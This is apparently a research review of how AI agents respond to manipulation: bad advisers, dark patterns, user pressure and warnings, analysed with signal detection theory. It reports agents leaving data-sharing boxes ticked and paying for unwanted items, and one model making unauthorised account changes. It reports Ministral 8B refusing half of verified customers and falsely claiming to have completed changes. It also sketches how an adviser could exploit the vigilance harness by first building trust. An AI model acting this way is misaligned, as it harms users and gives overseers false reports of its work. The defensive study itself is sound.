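| Task | No adviser | Bad adviser | Good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Bad advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Agents with a bad adviser chose the best listing slightly less often than they would have by picking at random.

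Being good at a task gave an agent little protection against bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, success without an adviser correlated only weakly with success under bad advice (.28, not statistically significant). DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash both completed every navigation task on their own, but with a bad adviser, Gemini completed three-quarters of them and DeepSeek a quarter.

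The scores of individual models are rough because there were so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate in navigation had the largest drop, from 75% to zero, but that rate covers only four tasks. Some of the models are also small or built for speed, so stronger ones may do better. Still, bad advice hurt every model on every kind of task, and the overall effect is too large and consistent to be an accident.

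Robinson and colleagues also tested models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bad advice lowered success by 20 points on average, although Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 did not get worse. Bad advice can evidently do harm even when there are no scams or viruses for the adviser to hide.

### Is it naive trust?

Robinson and colleagues tested whether agents follow bad advice because they can't tell that it is bad. They asked the same models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step). Bad advisers' suggestions averaged −0.47 and good advisers' averaged +0.54, and all six models rated the good suggestions higher. The researchers conclude that the agents could assess the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too naively.

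The results for different tasks offer some evidence that the agents' main problem was not a failure to recognize bad advice. Models rated bad suggestions lowest in web navigation (−0.62), yet bad advice did the most damage there. It did the least damage in code merging, where they rated it less harshly (−0.32). If the main problem had been recognition, bad advice would more likely have done more damage where models rated it less harshly. But navigation also takes several steps, with new advice at each one, so a bad adviser has more chances to mislead the agent.

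The researchers' further claim, that the agents could accurately assess the adviser's *intentions*, doesn't follow from the ratings. A model with the topic knowledge that half-price cars are often scams will rate buying one as a bad idea, whether the suggestion came from a swindler, an honest but mistaken adviser, or nobody. To show that a model understands motives, the researchers would have to keep the recommended car the same and change only what the adviser gains from the sale.

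Asking for a rating also changes the task. The acting agent had to reply with only its choice, such as the letter of a listing, while a model asked for a rating has to consider how good the suggestion is and has nothing else to do. Campbell and Kirmani's onlookers had a similar advantage over the busy customers. So the acting agents might never have considered whether the adviser meant well, rather than having believed that it did.

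Trust alone doesn't easily explain Claude Opus 4.8's results. Bad advice cut its success in online shopping from 70% to 30%, but good advice also lowered it, to 60%, and raised its average success across tasks by only 3 points. An agent that trusted every adviser should have gained more from the good ones. Bad advisers often warned of dangers, for instance that a safe link looked like malware, and perhaps a cautious model is easier to warn off the right answer than to reassure about it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't vary how alarming the messages were.

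Calling an agent "naive" may be too harsh even where it did trust the adviser. The agent had no information about the adviser's interests, and in the shopping and coding tasks it made only one choice. A rational listener gives some weight to a stranger's advice when there is no reason for suspicion. The agents' mistake was to give the advice more weight than things they could have worked out for themselves.

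Training may be a cause. Developers commonly reward answers that people like, which can teach a model to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this habit has grown into a general trust in others. However, they did not compare models with different training, and the adviser was not the agent's user, so the habit would have to have spread from users to advisers.

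A related failure is that language models don't challenge harmful beliefs. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) explains this using an idea from linguistics. Someone who asks how many days to fast to cure an infection takes for granted that fasting cures infections. A listener who just answers "three" accepts this assumption to keep the conversation going, which linguists call accommodation. A model could know that fasting doesn't cure infections but not say so, because the question was only about the number of days. The person asking may not be trying to persuade anyone, so this is a failure of epistemic vigilance more than of persuasion knowledge.

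### Keeping the adviser's words away from the decision

Robinson and colleagues designed a "vigilance harness", software that runs around the model and decides when the agent should take advice. For each decision, it questions the model three times, in separate conversations:

1. The first conversation includes the adviser's message. The model only has to state which action the adviser wants, such as buying the convertible.
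2. In the second, the model sees that action but not the adviser's message, and rates it from −1 to +1.
3. In the third, the model sees neither the message nor the rating, and chooses an action of its own.

However eloquent the adviser is, its arguments therefore never reach the model while it is judging or choosing. The harness then does some arithmetic with the rating, which the paper calls v. It keeps a number for its trust in the adviser, between 0 and 1, and treats (1 + v)/2 as the chance that a good adviser would have made this suggestion. The chance for a bad adviser is whatever remains, (1 − v)/2. Bayes' rule combines these with the current trust to give P, the updated probability that the adviser is good. To avoid overreacting, the harness moves only part of the way there:

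new trust = old trust + step size × |v| × (P − old trust)

Here |v| is the absolute value of the rating, so a weak rating changes trust less than a strong one. Finally, the harness compares trust with the agent's ability, meaning how often the agent succeeds without help. If the adviser's action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent takes the adviser's action when trust is higher and its own choice when ability is higher.

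Suppose that trust starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, the agent's ability is 0.7, and the adviser makes a good suggestion that the model rates +0.5. A good adviser would make it with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.25, so P is 0.75. The step size times the rating is 0.25, so trust moves a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, to 0.56. This is below the agent's ability, so the agent sticks to its own choice. If the adviser keeps making equally good suggestions, trust rises to 0.62, 0.67 and then 0.72, so the agent first follows the advice on the fourth suggestion.

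An adviser could exploit this rule by making helpful suggestions until the agent trusts it, then making harmful ones. After ten suggestions rated +0.5, trust is about 0.90. If the adviser then makes a harmful suggestion and the model correctly rates it −0.5, trust falls only to 0.86. This is still above 0.7, so the agent follows a suggestion that its own check has just marked as harmful. It would do so three times before trust fell low enough to stop it. The advisers in the experiments were either helpful or harmful throughout, so the results don't show how the harness handles one that switches. A simple fix would be to reject any suggestion with a clearly negative rating, whatever the adviser's record.

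### The harness and a warning compared

The researchers compared the harness with a much simpler protection, a two-sentence warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. With bad advisers, the harness raised the success rate by 36.4 points on average, and the warning raised it by 18.1. With good advisers, the harness lowered the success rate by 17.2 points, and the warning lowered it by 15.6. The table shows the resulting success rates.

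| Protection | Bad adviser | Good adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |
| Removing the adviser | 71% | 71% |

The warning contained no facts about cars, websites or code, so its benefit suggests that agents had knowledge they weren't using. Similarly, in the sponsorship study by Wu and colleagues, a sentence about incentives made models' ratings more sensible. But the warning lowered performance with good advisers by nearly as much as it raised it with bad ones. When the advice was bad, it raised success at code merging by less than one point.

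The harness protects much better against bad advice, but going by the last row, an agent that deleted every message from the adviser would have done about as well overall. If half of all advisers were good, that agent would have succeeded 71% of the time and the harness 70%.

These averages hide a benefit in code merging. With the harness, agents chose the right change 83% of the time when the adviser was good and 63% when it was bad, compared with 67% on their own. Models gave good advice about code an average rating of +0.92, which was often high enough for the harness to accept it. In web navigation, models distrusted nearly every site and rated even good suggestions only +0.05. Agents with the harness succeeded there 67% of the time with good advice and 71% with bad advice, while agents without an adviser succeeded 79% of the time.

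The harness therefore depends on topic knowledge. It infers the adviser's intentions entirely from the quality of its suggestions, without using information about how the adviser is paid or whether it is using a known tactic. This works when the agent can judge those suggestions for itself. In Sokoban, where the models were worse at spotting bad moves, the simple warning gave better protection than the harness. The harness can help least when persuasion knowledge is most needed, which is when the agent can't judge the product but could work out why someone is recommending it.

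The results also depend heavily on the value given for the agent's own ability. Robinson and colleagues normally used an estimate based on each model's performance without advice. When they set it to 0.2 instead, agents followed almost any adviser, and success under bad advice fell to 1%. At 0.8, agents succeeded 68% of the time with a bad adviser and 66% with a good one, so the adviser made almost no difference. A developer can measure an agent's ability on a fixed set of tasks, but there will often be no such figure for an agent that takes on whatever its users ask.

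The harness records its ratings, so a user can see why the agent took or ignored advice. But it produces more text for each decision than the warning does, which makes it more expensive to run.

### When the web page is the persuader

A web page can manipulate an agent without giving it any advice, by using design tricks known as "dark patterns". Examples are pre-ticked boxes and refusal buttons with wording such as "No thanks, I like paying more". In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real websites and created 313 tasks in which a user would encounter them. The 29 human participants avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the five agents' avoidance rates ranged from 62% to 68%. The table gives the rates for five of the nine types.

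| Trick | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| False signs of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Shaming people who decline | 85% | 83–97% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Paid or unwanted options selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Important information hidden from view | 18% | 8–15% |

The agents handled social pressure well but did badly with tricks that work if the user does nothing. None of the differences between people and individual agents on particular tricks was statistically significant, so neither appears clearly better than the other. But the people were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, and other groups might do worse.

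Avoiding a trick doesn't require recognising it, so Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, examined what agents wrote about their decisions as well as what they did. One human participant in the study reported closing anything that pops up by instinct, "even if it's good for me". The study tested six agents on 16 websites, each with a different trick. All six avoided false urgency, false scarcity and shaming, but no agent mentioned a trick on more than six of the 16 sites. When GPT-4o avoided a page that played on the emotions, it said it was choosing the first item with a reasonable price. In another case, the same rule could lead it to choose the item the seller was pushing.

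### Missing the trick, or noticing and carrying on

Some agents fell for a trick because they misunderstood the page. When GPT-4o was asked to subscribe to someone's videos, it ticked a box agreeing to personalised advertising because confusing wording led it to think this was necessary. Other agents may not have received the information they needed. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw only a picture of the page avoided pop-up advertisements 66% of the time, compared with 93% to 100% for agents that also got a list of the page's buttons taken from the underlying code. One likely reason is that the list included close buttons that were hard to see.

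The picture-only agents avoided 84% of the advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, while the others avoided between 45% and 69%. In some of the cases the researchers examined, the software had marked the button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the model never received the word and persuasion knowledge would not have helped.

Other agents noticed the relevant part of the page but carried on. In Tang and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a pre-ticked box that would share the user's information, and both left it ticked. One explained that it didn't need to do anything because the box was already ticked. Another site added an extra item to the shopping cart without being asked, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but paid for both. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user.

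That may be right, but a model can notice a ticked box without realising why somebody ticked it. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the change of meaning may never have happened, and the model may have assumed that this part of the form was already complete. Leaving the duplicate item in the cart is a clearer failure to act, but it hardly tests persuasion knowledge. The user wanted one item and the cart held two, so the agent should have removed one even if the shop had made an honest mistake. Of the people who did this task on their own, 70% avoided paying for the extra item.

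Written explanations are also incomplete evidence of what an agent noticed, because a model may take something into account without mentioning it. One of the six agents, OpenAI's Operator, gave its reasons only when the researchers asked for them afterwards. A better test might give the same agent two versions of a page, one with the box already ticked and one with it empty, and ask it in both cases to make a purchase without sharing data. An agent that unticked the box when the user's wishes were explicit, but left it ticked when they were not, would be able to untick it and would lack only the idea that the user might object.

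Developers need to give an agent that misses a trick better information about the page or better knowledge of tricks, while an agent that notices the trick but carries on needs a clearer rule about what its user would want. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent sometimes stopped to ask the user before accepting terms or sharing information, which Tang and colleagues attribute to safety rules for sensitive actions. Such rules protect the user even if the agent doesn't realize the page is deceptive, but not against tricks that involve no sensitive action.

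### Why capable agents can look more gullible

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents, all running on GPT-4o, on specially built websites. A single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Skyvern was among the best at completing tasks. It got past pop-ups and forms quickly, often by agreeing to everything in them.

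These results don't show that Agent-E is six times as vigilant. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents had avoided a trick but failed the task. In most of them, the agent had become stuck or had never reached the trick, such as an unwanted warranty offered at the checkout.

A more useful measure is how often an agent both completed the task and avoided the trick. The six agents were much closer together on this measure, ranging from 13% to 22%, with Skyvern at 16% and Agent-E at 22%. The figures are low partly because the tasks were difficult. Even the best of these agents failed about a quarter of them when there was no trick.

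Adding more tricks to a page made some agents fall for ones they had avoided before. Skyvern avoided a pop-up with shaming language when it appeared alone, but complied with it when two other obstructions were present. The agent BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations until three more tricks appeared, and then clicked "donate now". It may have clicked the button by accident, because it had opened several overlapping windows and was clicking on things behind them, apparently without a clear plan. The resemblance to the effect of mental load on shoppers may therefore be superficial.

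Warnings helped only partly here too. Ersoy and colleagues tried three kinds: general advice to be careful, examples of possible tricks, and exact instructions for avoiding the trick on the page. The exact instructions worked best, but agents still fell for the tricks 43% of the time. This result comes from just two scenarios, but if an agent fails even after being told what the trick is and how to avoid it, more persuasion knowledge is unlikely to solve the problem.

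The models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may handle such pages better, but sponsored listings still worsened GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in the CAVEAT tests.

### People watching agents

A person who supervises an agent might catch what it misses. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do eight tasks themselves and watch recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip the rest of it if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Supervision raised the avoidance rate for 10 of the 16 tricks, including pre-ticked boxes (from 33% to 80%) and confusing questions (from 46% to 82%). Four other tricks fooled nobody in either condition. Avoidance fell for the remaining two, including pages that made registration look compulsory (from 40% to 25%).

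Much of the improvement came from people stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, rather than from noticing more tricks. People said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One said afterwards, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

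Campbell and Kirmani's onlookers saw through a salesperson more easily than busy customers did. These supervisors may not have had the same advantage over the agent, because they were busy too. They had to follow the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and several found this demanding. A supervisor who sees only the agent's final choice and the alternatives it rejected might be more like an onlooker.

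## When detection turns into blanket distrust

In the experiments with advisers, the warning and the vigilance harness both protected agents from bad advice but kept them from much of the benefit of good advice. A target that refuses more often isn't necessarily a better judge, and signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish caution from good judgement. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of Second World War radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aeroplane or static.

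### Separating judgement from caution

The hit rate H is the share of honest persuasion attempts that the target yields to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of manipulative attempts that it yields to.

The theory assumes that each message leaves the target more or less convinced that the persuader is right, and that the target yields when its conviction passes a cut-off. Honest messages tend to be more convincing, but the two kinds overlap. In the simplest version, conviction follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

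d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the two centres:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the target is reluctant to yield, and a negative c means it yields readily. The table shows four invented targets.

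| Target | Yields to honest persuaders (H) | Yields to manipulators (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 93% | 69% | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 31% | 7% | 1 | +1 |
| Better judge | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

If a lesson turned the trusting target into the suspicious one, manipulators would succeed 7% of the time instead of 69%, but the target would also refuse most honest people and be no better at telling them from manipulators. A teacher who measured only how often manipulators succeed would miss this and consider the lesson a success. The better judge yields to more manipulators than the suspicious target does, but it accepts nearly three times as many honest requests.

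### Shoppers who expect the worst

Distrust can spread from one persuader to others. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, describes experiments by Darke and Ritchie in which people deceived by an advertisement responded worse to later ones, whether from the same advertiser or a different one. The effect was still present 24 hours later. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that people disappointed by a product could come to distrust even unrelated products and companies.

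These results don't prove that people overreacted. Someone who learns that one advertiser lied has some reason to think advertisers in general lie more than she had supposed. To show an overreaction, researchers would have to compare her responses to honest and deceptive advertisements and see whether she had become any better at telling them apart.

Ray also describes a study by Main, Dahl and Darke that came closer to showing an error. Its subjects were 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. Sales clerks flattered some customers before they bought and others afterwards, and chatted with the rest without flattering them. The customers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. A clerk has an obvious motive to flatter someone before a sale and much less of one after the customer has paid, so a rational listener should be less suspicious of the later compliment.

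In the thesis *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2005) reports that people who read about flattery in written scenarios responded more negatively to a compliment after the purchase than the situation justified. Customers in a real shop distinguished even less between flattery before and after the purchase, and mostly reacted to whether they had been flattered at all. People responded only slightly better to flattery that followed a negative comment. Main calls this excessive suspicion the "sinister attribution error".

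The customers may have had better reasons than this name suggests. A clerk might flatter a customer after a sale so that she comes back or keeps the glasses. The clerks in the kiosk study also used three set statements, so customers who doubted their sincerity were right. Many people distrust sales staff before they enter a shop. UBC News cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. A customer also loses very little by ignoring a sincere compliment.

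### Games that teach the tactics of misinformation

The best evidence that lessons about tactics can increase caution without improving judgement comes from research on fake news. In an online game called *Bad News*, players earn followers by spreading misinformation with six techniques, such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Its designers compare the game to a vaccine because a weakened dose of misinformation is meant to prepare players for the real thing. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before.

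Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, objected that this could happen even if players had merely become more suspicious of all news. They reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a method that doesn't assume bell curves of equal width. Participants had rated each headline on a scale, so the researchers could count only the highest rating as "true", then the two highest, and so on, calculating a hit rate and a false-alarm rate each time. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. The games made players more inclined to call any headline false, but did not improve discrimination when the true and false headlines were comparable.

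One Indian study of 1,002 people was an exception, with a moderate improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But all the participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. However, each set had only two true headlines, and a sample of 150 is too small to detect a very small improvement.

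Researchers who favour inoculation have replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. This directly contradicts the earlier reanalysis.

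Stafford finds the new result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the false headlines contained unrealistically obvious signs of being false, for example, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and coworkers also supported inoculation, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) question its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

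Part of the disagreement may come from studies that compare the same people before and after a game. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, scepticism rose by 1.40 standard deviations among players of *Bad News* and by 0.55 in the control group. Rating headlines twice may be enough to make people warier, though the increase was much larger among players.

Feedback seems to help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added feedback exercises to the game *Bad News*. According to figures Seabrooke and colleagues give for one experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played the game became 0.35 standard deviations more sceptical but no better at discriminating. Those who also did the exercises became only 0.16 standard deviations more sceptical, and their discrimination improved,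 but by only 0.06. Lessons about tactics can probably improve people's judgement a little, but lessons that show people only how others deceive them may increase their suspicion more than they improve their judgement.

### Fact-checks and warnings

Even ordinary advice about misinformation can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants read two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group did not. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

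In the United States, fact-checks that named whoever had made the false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true statements almost as much as in false ones (0.13 points versus 0.14). Alternatives designed to avoid this side effect, such as telling readers that misinformation is less common than they might think, did no better overall. Results in Poland were similar, while none of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. All the effects had disappeared when the American participants were surveyed again a week later.

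Hoes and colleagues also subtracted the average rating of the false statements from that of the true ones. Only the fact-checks in the United States increased this difference, and one version of the news coverage reduced it in Poland. Seabrooke and colleagues warn that even such differences mix discrimination with bias, so they are weaker evidence than the curves. Stafford treats these experiments as an independent test of inoculation, but they did not include an inoculation game and are more relevant to the general warnings that developers give to agents.

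People already tend to doubt the news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 people from 40 countries. Participants told true news from false quite well, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

### Language that only sounds manipulative

A lesson or a detector can also fail because honest people, like the doctor with a truthful deadline, sometimes use the same language as manipulators. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this is one reason *Bad News* does little to help people tell real news from fake. Polarising language is one of its six techniques, but Hart and coworkers found that reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was also highly polarised. A reader who took polarising language as a sign of fake news would reject much of that coverage.

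Language models make a similar mistake when they take swearing in film dialogue for manipulation. Signal detection can show whether such a model lacks judgement (a low d′) or suspects too much (a high c), if we treat clearing a dialogue as yielding to it. According to the rounded rates reported for GPT-5 Chat, the model cleared 20% of honest film dialogues and 4% of manipulative ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of 1.3. It cleared 95% of honest courtroom exchanges and 54% of manipulative ones, for a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.9.

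GPT-5 Chat was therefore better at telling manipulators from honest speakers in court than in films, even though it missed more than half of the manipulators in court because it readily judged speakers honest. In films, it caught nearly every manipulator because it was so quick to suspect manipulation. A developer who wanted to improve it would need to make it more suspicious of lawyers and less suspicious of film characters. A general instruction to be more vigilant would worsen its excessive suspicion of film characters.

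### Seven models and a user who disagrees

Basta and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias directly in seven models. Each model first answered about 1,860 questions four times each, on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. From the questions on which a model gave the same answer every time, the researchers kept up to 150 that it had got right and up to 150 that it had got wrong. A simulated user then used the same words to push the model towards a wrong answer on the first set and towards the right answer on the second.

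The user disagreed plainly, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or kept repeating his answer, but never gave an argument. A user claiming expertise might first say that he worked in the field and then, if the model didn't give in, call himself a leading authority. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check. The table shows how often the models adopted the answer of a user who claimed expertise.

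| Model | User is right (H) | User is wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 7% | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 56% | 5% | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 88% | 62% | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 88% | 66% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 90% | 75% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 82% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 97% | – | – |

Llama gave in almost every time, so its sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) mean little. Across the four kinds of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. Yet the GPT-6 models accepted the fewest valid corrections. Someone who tested only whether models admit their mistakes would have ranked Llama first and the two GPT-6 models last, even though those two were the best at telling when to give in.

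GPT-6 Luna is also a real example of a model whose cut-off moved while its ability to tell right users from wrong ones stayed the same. When users disagreed plainly, it gave in to 46% of those who were right and 4% of those who were wrong. When they just kept repeating their answer, the figures rose to 83% and 25%. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.6 in both cases, but its cut-off (c) fell from 0.9 to −0.1.

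Five of the seven models gave in more often when users cited a textbook than when they simply disagreed. The citations also made four of these models, DeepSeek and the three Ministral models, worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek gave in to 93% of users who cited a source for the right answer and 97% of those who cited one for a wrong answer. Some extra trust in a citation is reasonable, because people who name a textbook usually have one in mind. The models' poorer judgment of who was right is harder to excuse, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that knew which books existed could have used the citations to improve its judgment.

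More forceful wording made only Ministral 14B significantly more likely to give in, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to. When the pressure rose during a conversation, models were nearly always most likely to yield at the first challenge. Most models usually acknowledged afterwards that the user's message had influenced them. Ministral 8B denied it in about 30% of the cases where it had given up a correct answer, but this measure is less reliable because human coders often disagreed about what counted as a denial.

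### What the scores measure

The high scores of the GPT-6 models are not strong evidence of persuasion knowledge. Right and wrong users said the same things, so apart from the invented textbooks, nothing in a message showed which kind of user had sent it. A model could tell only by looking at the question again. A model that is better at law or mathematics will find more of its own errors this way and abandon fewer correct answers, even if it has no persuasion knowledge. The messages also showed no sign of manipulative intent, since a user who insists on a wrong answer may just be mistaken.

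The two sets also contained different questions. Questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, and it may drop those answers more readily whoever is asking. In the control condition, where the user only asked for a double-check, the models changed 3% to 40% of their wrong answers and up to 21% of their right ones, which suggests that this happened. Basta and colleagues accept that d′ measures discrimination on these particular questions and does not directly show that a model recognises a valid correction. They also did not test the assumption that the two bell curves have the same width.

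In the second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account. The rules allowed this only if a system message confirmed that the customer had entered a valid code. Customers claimed expertise, cited sources, repeated themselves or said that everyone agreed with them. Five of the models, including DeepSeek and Llama, never changed an address without valid verification and carried out at least 98% of verified requests. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of these followed a claim of authority.

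So a model that gives in easily about facts may still keep to a rule when it acts. The task was simpler, however, because the system showed the agent whether the code was valid and the agent had instructions to trust that result, so it didn't need to judge whether the customer was honest. A customer with a stolen code would have passed the check. The researchers also used only one type of account problem.

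Ministral 8B is the clearest case of caution that could be mistaken for vigilance. It made only 12 unauthorised changes in 960 conversations, which looks almost as good as the five models that made none. But it also refused 50.4% of customers whose codes the system had confirmed, and in another 20% of those conversations it falsely told the customer that it had changed the address. Persuasion was not its main problem, because it had failed in every scenario even when customers applied no pressure.

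### Asking for evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to revise answers only on evidence. If a user insisted or claimed expertise, the model was to check its answer again rather than change it for that reason. It was to rework the problem if the user offered an argument, and ask for a reason if the user gave none. The researchers compared this instruction with a short warning not simply to agree with the user. They tested three of the models on the questions but did not try the instruction on the account-change task. These are the results when users claimed expertise.

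| Model | Instruction | User is right (H) | User is wrong (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 61% | 7% | 1.8 |
| | Warning | 49% | 4% | 1.7 |
| | Evidence | 32% | 1% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99% | 97% | – |
| | Warning | 97% | 79% | 1.0 |
| | Evidence | 38% | 11% | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3B | None | 88% | 62% | 0.8 |
| | Warning | 85% | 65% | 0.6 |
| | Evidence | 87% | 78% | 0.3 |

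With the evidence instruction, Llama gave in to 11% of wrong users instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections instead of 99%. Measured by d′, it was no better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones than with the short warning. The two instructions differed almost entirely in how readily Llama yielded, although the evidence instruction improved its judgement more than the warning did when users cited textbooks. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to yield but not clearly better at judging when it should. Ministral 3B gave in to more of the wrong experts than before, though its decline in discrimination was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

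The experiment may exaggerate how much harm the instruction would do in practice. A model that followed it would often ask users for their reasons, but the simulated users never answered. A real user who was right could explain the mistake and might then persuade the model to correct it. A model can therefore reasonably require more than a job title before changing its answer, provided it considers any argument the user gives.

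### When refusing everyone makes sense

Blanket distrust is sometimes rational. Let p be the share of attempts that are manipulative, L the loss from yielding to one of them, and G the loss from refusing an honest one. Yielding to everyone costs pL per attempt on average, and refusing everyone costs (1 − p)G. A target that tries to tell them apart loses

pFL + (1 − p)(1 − H)G

and this is less than the cost of refusing everyone only if

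H/F > pL / [(1 − p)G]

The table gives the total cost for a hypothetical agent that receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them manipulative. Refusing an honest request costs $10, and each successful manipulation costs either $200 or $5,000. The calculation uses the rates at which two of the models yielded to users who claimed expertise, but real requests would produce different rates.

| Policy | $200 per manipulation | $5,000 per manipulation |
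|---|---|---|
| Yield to everyone | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Refuse everyone | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Judge like Ministral 8B | $7,800 | $166,200 |
| Judge like GPT-6 Luna | $4,400 | $20,500 |
| Judge like GPT-6 Luna with the evidence instruction | $6,500 | $8,200 |

When a successful manipulation costs $200, even Ministral 8B's weak judgement is better than refusing everyone, and the evidence instruction makes GPT-6 Luna's results worse. At $5,000, an agent with GPT-6 Luna's rates without the instruction would do better to refuse everyone, but with the instruction its judgement is slightly better than refusing everyone. This last result is uncertain because it assumes that only 0.7% of manipulators succeed, a rate too small for the experiment to measure precisely. If the true rate were 2%, refusing everyone would be cheaper.

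How cautious a target should be also depends on how well it can judge. With bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off is

c = ln(pL / [(1 − p)G]) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. At $5,000 per manipulation, the best c is about 1.9 for an agent with a d′ of 1.75, which would then yield to 16% of honest requests. For an agent with a d′ of 0.5, the best c is 6.5, which in practice means never yielding at all. A poor judge facing high stakes is right to refuse nearly everyone, and its developers should not expect better instructions to change that.

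By the same formula, a poor judge among people who mostly mean well should trust almost everyone, which may be why it does three-year-olds little harm to believe their parents. News is usually closer to this case. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a general increase in scepticism could do more harm than good. Rejecting a true claim can also do more harm than believing a false one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue, for example, that rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is more harmful than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

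For an agent, though, the share of manipulators isn't fixed, because they can try again. If each attempt is independent, a manipulator who succeeds in 7% of conversations has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Software that limits repeated attempts would help without making the agent more suspicious of people who ask once. An agent that refuses everyone also never finds out who was honest, so it can't easily discover that it has become too strict.

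The agent could also check each request, an option the calculation so far leaves out. If a reliable check cost $3, checking all 1,000 requests would cost $3,000, less than any policy in the table. Sending a code to the address on file is such a check, and it works even if the agent can't tell an honest customer from a thief from their messages. But the agent still has to accept the result, and Ministral 8B turned away half of the customers who had passed the check.

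## Training models to resist manipulation and accept correction

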